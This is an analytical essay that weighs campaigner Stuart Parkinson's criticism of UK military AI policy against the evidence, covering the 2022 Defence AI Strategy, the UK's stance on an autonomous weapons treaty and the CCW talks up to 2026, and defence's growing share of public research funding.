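# Stuart Parkinson's critique of UK military AI policy and the Defence AI Strategy

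## Who Stuart Parkinson is and which UK policies are at issue

Stuart Parkinson is the executive director of Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a British membership organisation of science and technology professionals that campaigns on the ethics of their work. Since about 2018 he has criticised the UK's plans for military artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, and its refusal to back a treaty on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action). He also objects to the share of public research money that goes to military purposes. The government set out its plans most fully in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022. Parkinson appears never to have commented in print on that strategy by name. His objections concern the policies that led up to it, but much of what he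 disliked in them also went into the strategy.

According to his biography in SGR's *Staff and Directors*, Parkinson studied physics and electronic engineering, and an industrial placement on military projects led him to question the ethics of the career ahead of him. He then did a doctorate at Lancaster University on the mathematical modelling of climate change, and later researched climate and energy policy at the University of Surrey. He became SGR's director in 2003 after volunteering there for five years. His climate work influenced his later argument, in which he often compares the cost of weapons with spending on carbon cuts or overseas aid.

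SGR was founded in 1992 and has a handful of staff. It publishes a journal, *Responsible Science*, which Parkinson helps to edit. It accepts no military funding, a rule that Parkinson (2023), in *The military influence on UK science and technology*, suggested universities might adopt. The rule removes one conflict of interest but does not make SGR neutral. Parkinson's two main articles on military technology policy appeared in *Responsible Science*, and the rest of his case is available mostly as slides from talks to campaigners who were already sympathetic.

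### From the research strategy of 2020 to the review of 2021

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) published the first of these policies, its Science and Technology Strategy, in October 2020. The government had announced a large rise in public research spending that March with little detail on how it would use the money, and Parkinson (2022), in *Militarising research*, remarked on how quickly the MOD produced plans. The ministry sorted the science it wanted into seven "technology families". One covers AI, machine learning and data science, and another covers autonomous systems and robotics. The others include sensors, batteries, new materials, quantum computing and "effectors", a term that covers cyber weapons and directed energy weapons such as lasers.

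Parkinson took the breadth of this list as a sign that the MOD meant to bring most of British science, including universities, under its influence. The list is weak evidence for that, since any modern armed force has uses for batteries and sensors, and the MOD can call a field useful without directing it. The later AI strategy provides better evidence for his point.

In November 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced an extra £24 billion for the armed forces over four years. Parkinson (2021), in an article on British security policy after Brexit, called this the largest increase since the Korean War. Johnson said soldiers would be able to order "a swarm attack by drones". The money was an early result of the Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which the government published in March 2021 as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*.

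The MOD issued its own paper alongside, *Defence in a Competitive Age*, with the military detail. In it, the MOD promised a defence centre for AI, a National Cyber Force and a Space Command, and committed £2 billion over four years to a future combat aircraft that would rely on AI and drone technology. The Defence and Security Industrial Strategy covered arms companies and exports. Like Parkinson, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2021), which wants international limits on autonomous weapons, objected. It complained that the government had warned about other countries' unscrupulous use of AI without offering a matching assurance about its own.

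### What the Defence AI Strategy contains

Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, introduced the strategy less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its stated vision was for the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to be, in AI, "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". The MOD argues that rival states are investing heavily in AI, and that swarming drones, fast missiles and cyber-attacks leave commanders less and less time to decide, so a force may often have to respond at machine speed. It calls the spread of AI "irresistible" but insists there must be no "race to the bottom" on safeguards.

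Before the strategy existed, Parkinson (2019) put the contrary view in *Threats from emerging weapons technologies*. He told a "No to NATO" conference in London that military research on disruptive technologies itself speeds up arms races, and that the only way out is to build trust, for example through arms control treaties. The MOD takes its rivals' programmes as given and asks how to keep up, whereas Parkinson argues that rivals also respond to Britain's programme. Neither side offers much evidence on how far other states react to what the UK does, and the UK is a smaller player in AI than the United States or China.

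The MOD draws four objectives from the vision: to become "AI ready" through training, recruitment and better data; to adopt and exploit AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage; to strengthen the British AI sector it draws on; and to influence how AI develops abroad. Under the second objective, it distinguishes "AI Now", mature techniques it can use almost at once, from "AI Next", research that might give a decisive edge in war. It expects many of the quickest gains to come from routine work such as finance, logistics, maintenance and sifting intelligence.

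The examples in the strategy are mostly of this kind. In a May 2021 exercise, soldiers tried out a machine-learning engine that cut their planning time by processing data on terrain and surroundings. The MOD describes this as the first use of AI on a British Army operation. Another project uses AI to pick out objects in classified satellite images. But the MOD also counted swarming drones among more than 200 AI-related research programmes already under way, and it says it particularly wants world-class systems, "including AI-enabled weapon systems".

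Responsibility for defence AI is split between the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets policy, and the Defence AI Centre, which began work in April 2022 and leads on research and technical questions. Each main branch had six months to send in a formal response, and the ministry planned to update the strategy after two years. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review went further in the same direction, recommending AI and autonomy as means to make the armed forces "ten times more lethal". In *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz warned that this could damage the military's ethical and legal standing.

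The chapter on industry and universities comes closest to Parkinson's own subject. The Ministry of Defence described AI and most other new technologies as "inherently dual use", meaning that the same results can serve civilian and military purposes. It called the AI sector a national resource "as vital now as coal and steel were in the industrial age". Half of its science and technology research budget already went to industry and academia. It proposed to send companies a "scaled demand signal", meaning it would show them a military market large enough that they would put their own money into research that defence could use. It would also take stakes in some firms and give outside developers access to its data, computing power and test sites. For universities, it planned stronger partnerships, staff exchanges and possibly placements for master's students in AI.

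Two months earlier, Parkinson had accused the government of deliberately blurring the line between civilian and military programmes, naming AI, shipbuilding and space as fields where this was happening. The strategy supports his claim that the two overlap, since the MOD presents the overlap as an asset, but it does not settle whether the overlap does harm. The MOD argues that its money and early purchases help civilian technologies mature, and that it will earn its partners' trust by explaining how it means to use their algorithms and by giving individual developers a way to raise concerns. Parkinson worries about what the same scientists would otherwise have worked on, which better explanations from the ministry do not address.

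### The ethical principles and their critics

The ethical side of the policy is in a companion paper, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry wrote it after 18 months of consultation with more than 100 experts, together with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. It contains five principles, which apply to office software and weapons alike:

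- Human-centricity: staff must assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action, over the system's whole life.
- Responsibility: nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of human accountability for what it does.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must know enough about its behaviour and limits for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended harms, such as discrimination that stems from skewed data, and reduce them.
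- Reliability: a system must perform as its designers intended and withstand attack.

An annex deals with autonomous weapons and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

These principles are sensible, and the law of war binds the MOD whether or not it follows them, but no independent body enforces them. Each major branch has an officer responsible for AI ethics, and the ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The panel is informal and cannot make decisions. The MOD chose its members, and the senior official it advises also chairs it. By June 2022 it had met three times and had played no part in the policy on autonomous weapons or on AI safety. The panel did include potential critics of the MOD, such as Richard Moyes of the arms-control group Article 36, as well as an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems.

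The most detailed criticism of both documents came from Drone Wars UK, a campaign and research group whose work Parkinson cites. Its report *Fine words, Few assurances* (December 2022) describes the MOD's handling of the ethical hazards as "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". The group suspects that the MOD adopted its principles as a formality and will now cite them whenever anyone challenges a particular use of AI. It also sees a conflict between the government's talk of human rights and its hurry to adopt the technology. It expects autonomy to be used first in low-risk work such as supply, under close supervision, and then to spread into weapons as the supervision loosens. The government worries that controls would hold back research, but the group replies that states already control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical science, all of which have civilian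 uses, without stifling the underlying research.

The box-ticking charge is about the MOD's motives, which can't be established from policy papers. The group has more evidence about the MOD's commitment to its principles. The MOD says it wants its approach to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. In a later commentary on the ethics panel, Drone Wars UK (2023) reported one member's view that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles", and replied that principles are pointless if they never get in the way of unethical conduct. The member may only have meant that good rules help engineers to work with confidence, which is also the MOD's position. But the MOD acknowledges in the companion paper that some weapons may prove impossible to deliver responsibly, and the principles would have to be an obstacle to those weapons.

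### Parkinson's texts against the timeline

SGR was publishing on military robots long before Parkinson took up the theme. Its list of main work in the field, *AI & robotics*, goes back to newsletter articles from 2007 and 2008. The list credits Parkinson once, as the second contributor to a November 2018 briefing, *Artificial intelligence: how little has to go wrong?*, which covers autonomous weapons, driverless cars and surveillance in the home. Andrew Simms, SGR's assistant director, was the lead author. Other people wrote the specialist articles on autonomous weapons, which Parkinson relies on. In the 2019 talk he put robotics and AI at the top of his list of emerging weapons, then referred his audience to an article by Peter Burt and spent his time on hypersonic, directed energy and cyber weapons.

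Parkinson addressed the subject most directly in *New weapons dangers* (Parkinson, 2020), a talk to the Green Party's conference on 2 October 2020, the same month as the MOD's research strategy. He argued that robotic weapons make it easier to break international law, as the use of drones for assassination had already done. He also argued that they lower the threshold for war because the attacker risks fewer casualties, and that they may kill more civilians through heavier use of air strikes, faster reactions and the different ways in which computers go wrong. He gave each objection a line or two on a slide, citing Drone Wars UK and the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

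Parkinson's emphasis then moves to money and universities. In *Military involvement in UK universities*, Parkinson (2021) told London members of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in January 2021 that the new spending would pull universities further into work on armed drones and other weapons. The May 2021 article in *Responsible Science* linked the interest in robotic warfare to the government's opposition to a treaty. In *The growing military involvement in UK universities*, Parkinson (2021) took the argument to a protest against DSEI, the London arms fair, that September. The second *Responsible Science* article, of 5 April 2022, reported that an AI-controlled drone swarm was first tested for British military use in 2020, and warned that armed robots with more autonomy would undermine efforts to ban autonomous weapons.

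The Defence AI Strategy came out ten weeks later. In July 2023, at a conference organised by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Parkinson repeated his 2021 point that the UK officially opposes lethal autonomous weapons but also opposes an international ban on them. He cited the 2021 defence paper and his own article from that year for this. His reference list does not include the strategy or its companion, which were by then a year old. In another talk (Parkinson 2024, in *Future War*), he criticised military claims that new arms technologies will markedly reduce civilian casualties.

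The gap matters more for some of his objections than for others. The strategy continued the approach he had described to research funding and the mixing of civilian and military science, so his case on those subjects still largely applies. But the MOD adopted a new test for autonomous weapons in June 2022, which criticism based on the 2021 documents does not address.

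## The objection to the UK position on autonomous weapons

Whether Britain is developing autonomous weapons depends a good deal on how the term is defined. The government and its critics have defined it differently, which explains part of their disagreement about the facts.

### Two definitions and a weapon that falls between them

The MOD's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, quoted in *Lethal and autonomous* (Burt, 2019), gave a demanding definition of an autonomous system. The system must be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It must also perceive its surroundings, choose between several courses of action and not depend on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. The MOD added that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that such systems might not exist for many years, if ever.

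The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons by what they do, regardless of how sophisticated they are. Its witness told a House of Lords committee that an autonomous weapon is one that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". The witness accepted that this definition includes air defence systems on warships and even landmines, as a very rudimentary case. The United States has used a similar definition since 2012, according to *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, which Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, submitted to the same committee.

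One of Enemark's examples, the Israeli-made Harpy, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that searches for its own target. Once activated, it flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. The Red Cross definition covers it because no operator has to stay in contact or approve the particular radar. The 2017 doctrine does not, because the Harpy only reacts to a type of signal and has no understanding of what its commander wants. The manufacturer limits how long and where it can fly, but the Harpy apparently has no reliable way of calling off the attack if people unexpectedly come near the radar.

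Under the 2017 definition, the UK could have built something like the Harpy and truthfully said it had no autonomous weapons. A different Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments, and gave ministers until that December to revise it. The MOD replied that it had "no plans to change" it, according to UNA-UK's *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*. The high threshold did keep ordinary automation, such as a ship's missile defences, out of a category that campaigners wanted to ban. But a broad definition does not commit anyone to a broad ban, because a treaty can define a weapon broadly and then only regulate its use.

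### Parkinson's case, step by step

Parkinson's argument is spread across two articles and several sets of slides. It starts from the government's stated opposition to autonomous weapons. In January 2021 the Ministry of Defence (2021) assured the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that British weapon systems would "always be under human control", and it has since said much the same.

Parkinson argues that the UK is developing the parts of such weapons anyway. His evidence is the 2020 drone swarm test and the planned combat aircraft, the Future Combat Air System. Manthorpe Rizatepe (2021), whose article in *Responsible Science* he cites, adds that in January 2021 the MOD's research laboratory presented a swarm of 20 drones of different sizes and functions.

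A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. In his October 2020 slides, Parkinson described one as a group of drones that a single operator flies or that follows a pre-programmed route, and neither arrangement requires a machine to choose whom to attack. He seems to have recognised this distinction, because in the same slides he called the decision to kill a "small extra step" and asked whether it had already happened. In July 2023 he listed drone swarms among the new British programmes and added "autonomous weapons?" after them. He was right to pose this as a question, and citing him as having shown that Britain builds autonomous weapons overstates his case.

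Burt supports the step better by arguing that drones develop in a modular way, so an autonomous weapon will probably appear as a new combination of existing parts, without anyone needing to start a programme by that name. The functions to watch are the "critical" ones connected with the use of force. A programme funded by the MOD's laboratory produced software to plan swarm missions and a system for handing targets from high-flying drones to lower ones. BAE Systems' experimental stealth drone, Taranis, could reportedly identify and attack targets by itself.

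These examples concern targeting, unlike much of the other evidence. Manthorpe Rizatepe, for instance, counts a contract for driverless ground vehicles as a sign that the MOD is keen on autonomous weapons, though the official she quotes said the vehicles were for logistics. The evidence shows that the UK has paid for components that somebody could assemble into an autonomous weapon, but not that the MOD intends to do so.

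Parkinson (2021) next points out that the government opposes a treaty. He wrote that ministers, while claiming to object to the weapons, argue that a treaty may "stifle innovation", which he called "a high risk position to take". The quotation marks suggest an official source, but his footnote cites Manthorpe Rizatepe's article, then unpublished. The version published that October does not contain the phrase. It quotes the MOD's letter of January 2021, in which officials wrote that a treaty which "hampers the legitimate development and use of such technologies would be counterproductive". The phrase is not in the letter either. Parkinson may have taken it from a draft of the article, or someone may have put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

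The slip matters a little because the MOD's argument in the letter was partly humanitarian. Officials wrote that some new technology helps armed forces comply with the laws of war and so protects civilians better, and that a treaty should not hinder it. "Stifle innovation" makes this sound like a concern only for industry. Parkinson was right on the main point, since the UK did oppose a treaty and possible harm to research was one of its reasons. A minister said so more bluntly in 2022.

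On these grounds, Parkinson warned in April 2022 that British armed robots would undermine efforts at a ban. He did not explain how, but he may have meant that a state with such systems in service, or close to it, has something to lose from a ban, and that other states will follow its example. In his 2021 article, he had treated the military's interest in such weapons as a clue to the government's motive, and Manthorpe Rizatepe likewise suspects that the UK fears losing a technological lead. Neither has evidence from inside government. But officials had themselves given the development of military technology as a reason for refusing a treaty, so Parkinson did not invent the connection.

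Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Written Submission to Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy* (September 2020) calls on the government to support an international treaty banning "killer robots" and to end funding for research that "may accelerate" their deployment. The submission names no individual author, but a few weeks later Parkinson urged Green Party members to support a treaty.

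A treaty could be narrow, forbidding only weapons that attack without adequate human control, but the funding demand has no obvious limit. Better navigation, sensors or batteries might all contribute to an autonomous weapon, and if Burt is right about modular development, it would be hard to identify projects that would not. SGR would need a test for which projects count, perhaps one based on Burt's critical functions, but the submission does not offer one.

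### Existing law and the 2022 annex

The government's longest-standing reply is that existing law already deals with the problem. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. According to Computer Weekly, the defence minister Baroness Goldie told the Lords in November 2021 that the UK and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument". The MOD must also review the legality of every new weapon before using it.

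Enemark doubts that a machine could follow these rules by itself. A sensor can detect an object shaped like a rifle, but somebody still has to judge who is carrying it and why, and no formula exists for weighing a human life against a military objective. The government can accept this and reply that the law therefore already forbids such a machine. Manthorpe Rizatepe's objection is harder to answer. She argues that the drafters of the existing rules could not have imagined fully autonomous weapons. She also argues that a treaty could add specific duties, such as minimum standards of reliability, and stigmatise states that break them. General principles also leave each state to decide whether its own weapons comply.

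The government gave a fuller answer in the annex of June 2022, which set a test of "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence said there that using weapons that fail the test could not satisfy humanitarian law. Much like the Red Cross's approach, the test is based on what the weapon does and what part people play in it, not on whether the machine understands intent. In its initial reaction, *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign called it significant that the government recognised a line machines should not cross, but complained of a lack of detail.

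The MOD does not fully define what counts as human involvement. It says this could mean supervision in real time, or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. That example is reasonable, but the same wording might also permit the Harpy, since somebody decides beforehand where it will fly, for how long and what kind of signal it will attack. The annex does not make clear whether this would count as enough involvement.

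Enemark proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", with five signs by which to recognise it:

- people control the critical functions, which are choosing targets and firing at them;
- they can step in while there is still time;
- they do not trust the AI too much;
- it would be fair to blame them if something went wrong;
- the designers built the control into the system.

The Harpy does badly on the second, because nobody can be sure of stopping it when civilians approach. Enemark agrees with the MOD that the right degree of control varies with the circumstances, and thinks that milder forms are enough in some of them, but he objects that the government has not said what the minimum is. The MOD uses the word "meaningful" in the annex but attaches no tests to it. In September 2022 a peer asked whether officers would get guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable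 (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). The ministry's current ethical guidance on AI is Joint Service Publication 936. Critics at an event reported by UNA-UK thought it contained too little on the protection of civilians.

The annex weakens one part of Parkinson's case, because after June 2022 nobody could fairly say that the UK opposed only science-fiction weapons. But the UK decides for itself whether a weapon is acceptable, which is one of the reasons campaigners want a treaty.

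### Can the UK oppose both the weapons and a ban?

The two positions don't strictly conflict, though Parkinson presents them side by side as if they obviously did. A government can dislike a weapon and still think a treaty against it would be redundant, unenforceable or badly drafted.

The difficulty is with the particular reasons the UK has given. Soon after the annex came out, a peer asked whether the government would support a treaty to prohibit weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and to regulate the rest. The peer's description of the prohibited weapons used the MOD's own wording. The minister said no, in an answer reproduced on the parliamentary website Parallel Parliament, writing that humanitarian law was already robust and that without agreed definitions a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which "could severely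 impact legitimate research and development".

These reasons are hard to reconcile. If the MOD can describe a class of weapons clearly enough to call them unlawful and promise never to build them, it should be able to describe them in a treaty. A treaty limited to that class would not ban anything that is now lawful. UNA-UK had made a similar point about the letter of January 2021, and asked the government to publish any research it had done on how a treaty would affect technology that protects civilians.

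The government can answer that a national policy can stay loose because British officials interpret it, but a treaty has to mean the same in Moscow as in London, and a state acting in bad faith would exploit any vagueness. This is a good reason to bargain hard over the text, but a much weaker reason to refuse to support negotiations. The UK's position is therefore not contradictory, but the peer exposed a weakness in it that Parkinson misses in his shorter version.

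### The Lords committee and the missing definition

In December 2023 the Lords committee that had heard Enemark and the Red Cross published its report on AI in weapon systems. The UK had earlier used a strange definition of autonomous weapons, but by then it had no operational definition, according to the committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*. The committee found this surprising and told the government to adopt one. It also wanted ministers to lead international efforts to prohibit the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

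The government responded in February 2024 but still did not adopt a definition. When the Lords debated the report that April, one peer quoted the MOD's reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). The MOD thought that such terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that too narrow a definition would soon be out of date and might hold back the international talks. The peer disagreed, arguing that a future-proofed definition was possible and would give Britain more influence abroad.

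The Red Cross witness had in effect already answered the MOD's second worry. The witness agreed with the government that a definition tied to particular technologies would become redundant very quickly, and gave this as a reason to define the weapons by how they apply force. Such a definition covers a landmine as well as a drone with the latest software, so new technology does little to date it. The MOD's annex takes the same approach when it refers to weapons that identify, select and attack. If that wording is good enough for a statement of what the UK will never do, it is hard to see why it would become outdated too quickly to serve as a definition.

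### The UK in Geneva, 2023 to 2026

The government's remaining argument is that states should keep negotiating in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members meet in Geneva. The MOD argues that rules must involve all the key actors to work, and a treaty that the major military powers ignored would leave out the states with the most advanced weapons. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. UNA-UK pointed out in 2021 that states had negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. The UK disagreed at first with moving those talks, then joined them and signed both treaties. UNA-UK asked the government to plan for the possibility that the CCW would fail again.

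In 2023 the UK backed a joint proposal with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea that applied existing law to autonomous weapons. In a statement to the CCW's expert group, the UK argued that a "retroactive ban on technology as we understand it today" would not withstand rapid change. But it joined the consensus that year on a stronger mandate, under which the group would draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding.

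In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, under which states sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. The UK government wrote in its *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that states committed to peace would need to embrace the opportunities of AI.

The UK position changed little under the government elected in July 2024. In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, the arms-control group Article 36 urged the new ministers to back a treaty, pointing to regional commitments from Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa, and to a large conference that Austria had held in Vienna that April. When a parliamentarian asked in October 2024 whether the government supported a treaty, the defence minister Lord Coaker answered by describing the CCW process (Parallel Parliament,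 *Autonomous Weapons*, 2024).

A year later, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty answered a question about whether the UK supported treaty negotiations in 2027. His answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), called the CCW "the appropriate forum" because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", but did not say whether the UK supported a treaty. In a working paper the same month, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the expert group's draft, known as the rolling text, as the group's best chance of fulfilling its mandate. This position was softer than in 2022, when the government had rejected new binding rules outright. But when France, Germany and 40 other states declared the draft ready for negotiation, the UK did not join them. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* contrasts this silence with the joint statement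 that the UK had led in New York, which Article 36 took as an attempt to stop states discussing the matter outside Geneva.

The CCW, the UK's preferred forum, was tested at its review conference in November 2026. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support.

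Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft protocol was weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and overnight it was reduced to "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status.

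Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for the failure in Geneva and does not mention the UK. This counts against Parkinson's 2022 prediction, at least in its simple form. Efforts at a ban did fail, but British drone programmes played no visible part, and two much larger military powers were enough to cause the failure. The outcome is a bigger problem for the government's argument that the CCW is the right forum. Doughty had praised the CCW because it works by consensus, but consensus allowed Russia to strike out the word "negotiate". Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions.

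## The objection to military priorities in research

Parkinson's April 2022 article, *Militarising research*, is about what scientists are paid to work on. In 2020 the government had promised to raise public spending on research from £10.5 billion in 2019 to £22 billion a year by 2024–25. Several scientific bodies complained that its targets were too low, but Parkinson thought the purpose of the spending mattered more than the amount.

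Parkinson argues that the MOD's "technology families" extend into most of British science, and that official strategy mixes military with civilian programmes, so military and industrial aims come to depend on each other. As military budgets grow, he argues, money and expertise move towards weapons and away from work on poverty, health and climate change.

### Dual-use research and the civilian funders

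Most of the research at issue is dual-use. *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), written for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describes one example, a project on robot swarms at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, and the University of Southampton. The researchers are developing algorithms and interfaces for groups of autonomous robots, which they say are intended for disaster response. Thales, a French defence company, is a partner. Swarms searching for flood survivors or for tanks both have to divide up an area, avoid collisions and report what they find, so much of the software could serve either purpose.

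Dual use also complicates Parkinson's case, because military money can produce civilian benefits, such as the satellite navigation in phones. His objection is strongest where the sponsor's needs change the research. For example, an army might pay for swarms that resist jamming, which would do little for a rescue service.

Parkinson also looked for military influence on programmes that only civilian bodies fund. He pointed to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new £800 million funder of high-risk research. The government modelled it on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and subjected it to fewer ethical controls than other funders. He also thought the government's preference for nuclear power over renewables was hard to explain without the close links between the civil and military nuclear industries. Neither example proves much, because a civilian agency can copy DARPA's management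 without its aims, and governments have other reasons to want nuclear power.

Parkinson had to infer the blurring of civilian and military research in 2022, but UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of civilian science, now describes it as policy. In *Defence: Innovation and Research*, the science minister Ian Murray (2026) told Parliament in March that UKRI was putting £550 million into defence and national security. UKRI's policy statement *National security and defence research* commits it to "maximising the contribution" that its research can make in this area, "including through dual use".

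### Did the money come from civilian science?

In his July 2023 talk, Parkinson put military research at 13% of government research spending in 2021, behind only health and the general advancement of knowledge, and at 16 times government spending on renewable energy research. He cautioned that industry funds much of the research on renewables and that he had no comparable figures for it. The ratio therefore gives some indication of the government's priorities but doesn't measure the country's total effort.

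His slides also mention "£6.6bn extra spending" on military research over four years. This is a mistake, because £6.6bn was the minimum total. His own 2022 article had correctly said that spending would rise "to at least £6.6bn", and the defence minister James Cartlidge (2024), in *Defence: Research*, called the sum "a minimum required spend" for the whole period. The MOD had been spending about £1.1 billion a year, so the plan guaranteed only a little over £2 billion of new money. But the ministry spent over £6 billion in the first three years and about £3 billion in the fourth, nearly £5 billion more than it would have spent at the earlier rate.

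Parkinson's most serious claim is that money was "being directly taken from civilian science budgets", especially from overseas aid. He based it on the official figures for the financial year 2021–22 in the Office for National Statistics' *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2023). Spending on military research rose by £768 million, or 72%, while spending on civilian research fell by £748 million, or 5.8%.

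The military rise and the civilian fall were close in size, but that does not show that one funded the other. According to the Office for National Statistics, the military rise came from the £6.6 billion the government set aside in its 2020 Spending Review. In a written answer headed *Ministry of Defence: Research*, the science minister George Freeman attributed the civilian fall to the end of a one-off £300 million programme for laboratories and of emergency Covid research.

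Freeman had an obvious interest in a harmless explanation. But in *Fall in UK Government R&D spending in 2021* (2023), the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for more research spending, also pointed to Covid money. Civilian science lost roughly another £800 million that year through a Brexit-related decline in British payments into EU research programmes.

The claim is best supported on aid. CaSE put the cut in aid spending at £256 million, and Parkinson put the cut in overseas development research at £331 million, so aid accounts for between a third and a little under half of the civilian fall. The same government chose to cut aid and spend more on the military, and it is fair to criticise those priorities, but they are not evidence that anyone moved the full £748 million from the civilian budget to the military one.

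Parkinson warned his audience that revised statistics made historical comparisons difficult. The revision does not affect his comparison of 2020 with 2021, because the new method applies from 2019 onwards, but it does affect comparisons over longer periods. CaSE said the 2021 increase only returned military research to about its 2014 to 2018 level. But the MOD's reported total fell from £1,647 million in 2018–19 to £1,017 million a year later, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, and the change of method explains at least part of that fall. The older figures would probably be lower under the new method, so CaSE's comparison makes the 2021 increase look more like a recovery than it was.

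The latest figures show government spending on both military and civilian research growing. According to the Office for National Statistics' *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026), total spending rose 11.6% in 2024–25 to £20.4 billion. MOD spending rose faster, by 16.1% to £3.1 billion, but spending by UKRI and the civil departments also increased.

The balance of government R&D spending has still shifted towards defence. Rathbone (2026), in *Government R&D expenditure grows as the balance shifts*, calculates for CaSE that the MOD's share rose from 8.3% in 2019 to 16% in 2024, while UKRI's fell from 42% to 36%. Britain now ranks third in the OECD for the share of its government research budget that goes to defence, according to a parliamentary briefing reproduced in WiredGov's *Research and development (R&D) for UK defence* (2026). Parkinson was right about the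 direction of priorities, though his transfer claim went too far. These totals cover everything from nuclear warheads to software and do not separate out spending on AI.

### Military money in universities

Parkinson accepts that military money is a small part of universities' income. He argues that it matters because funders direct it to engineering, computing and physics, where it gives the armed forces and arms companies a reliable supply of trained scientists and some sympathetic professional contacts. He also thinks it discourages ethical questions.

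Parkinson estimates that military funding for universities totals hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but calls the figures very uncertain. In April 2025 the defence minister Lord Coaker told Parliament that the Ministry of Defence could not identify research contracts in its purchasing system. Its main laboratory spent £461 million on such contracts in 2023–24, of which 4.8%, or about £22 million, went to universities. Grants and naval contracts bring the known total to around £37 million. Parkinson's estimate is far higher, but it also includes funding from arms companies, foreign governments and schemes run jointly with the research councils, and Coaker had figures for only some parts of the ministry.

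For AI and robotics, the main evidence is the campaign's 2022 count. Between July 2021 and March 2022, student researchers searched public sources on 13 institutions and found 65 programmes "at risk" of contributing to autonomous weapons. They chose institutions with known links to the MOD and arms companies, so the count is weak evidence about British universities in general. They also sent more than 15 freedom of information requests but received no full answers.

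"At risk" has a broad meaning here. Griffiths and colleagues counted work that might either go into an autonomous weapon or help somebody develop one, "even if indirectly", and they state that they are not inferring that every project currently does so. They rated projects as follows:

- Higher risk: the purpose is to contribute to weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming, and the MOD or a contractor with a record in military autonomy is paying.
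- Medium risk: the research has dual-use potential, as with software for self-driving vehicles.
- Lower risk: no military use is apparent, as with a project on how to regulate autonomous technology.
- Insufficient information: too little is public to give a rating.

Only 17 of the 65 received the higher rating. One was the Southampton swarm project, even though its stated purpose was disaster response. The campaigners based that rating on the technology and on Thales's involvement, which are good reasons to ask questions but don't establish a military purpose. Southampton told them it had "consistently, and without exception" refused to design or develop weapons. Cambridge protested "in the strongest terms" at the suggestion that its research might contribute to autonomous weapons.

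The campaign's finding about safeguards is firmer. None of the 13 institutions mentioned autonomous weapons or military research in its research ethics policy. In an interview with the campaigners, a Cambridge roboticist said they did not actively support autonomous weapons, but would consider working with bodies connected to such weapons if this kept their research funded. This is the kind of pressure Parkinson has in mind, although the example comes from one interview.

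Edwards (2023), a doctoral student at Sussex and SGR's liaison to the campaign, summarised the count in *Responsible Science* and wrote that it showed the "vital role" of universities in the government's "pursuit of killer robots". This claim is stronger than the original, in which Griffiths and colleagues say that none of the MOD's current projects is intended to produce a lethal autonomous weapon. Parkinson was more careful in his talk a month later and kept the words "even if indirectly" when he quoted the count. Edwards adds that the campaign wrote to the heads of all 13 institutions in October 2022 to ask for more openness and better ethical review, and received few replies.

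### Refusal, and a presumption against military funding
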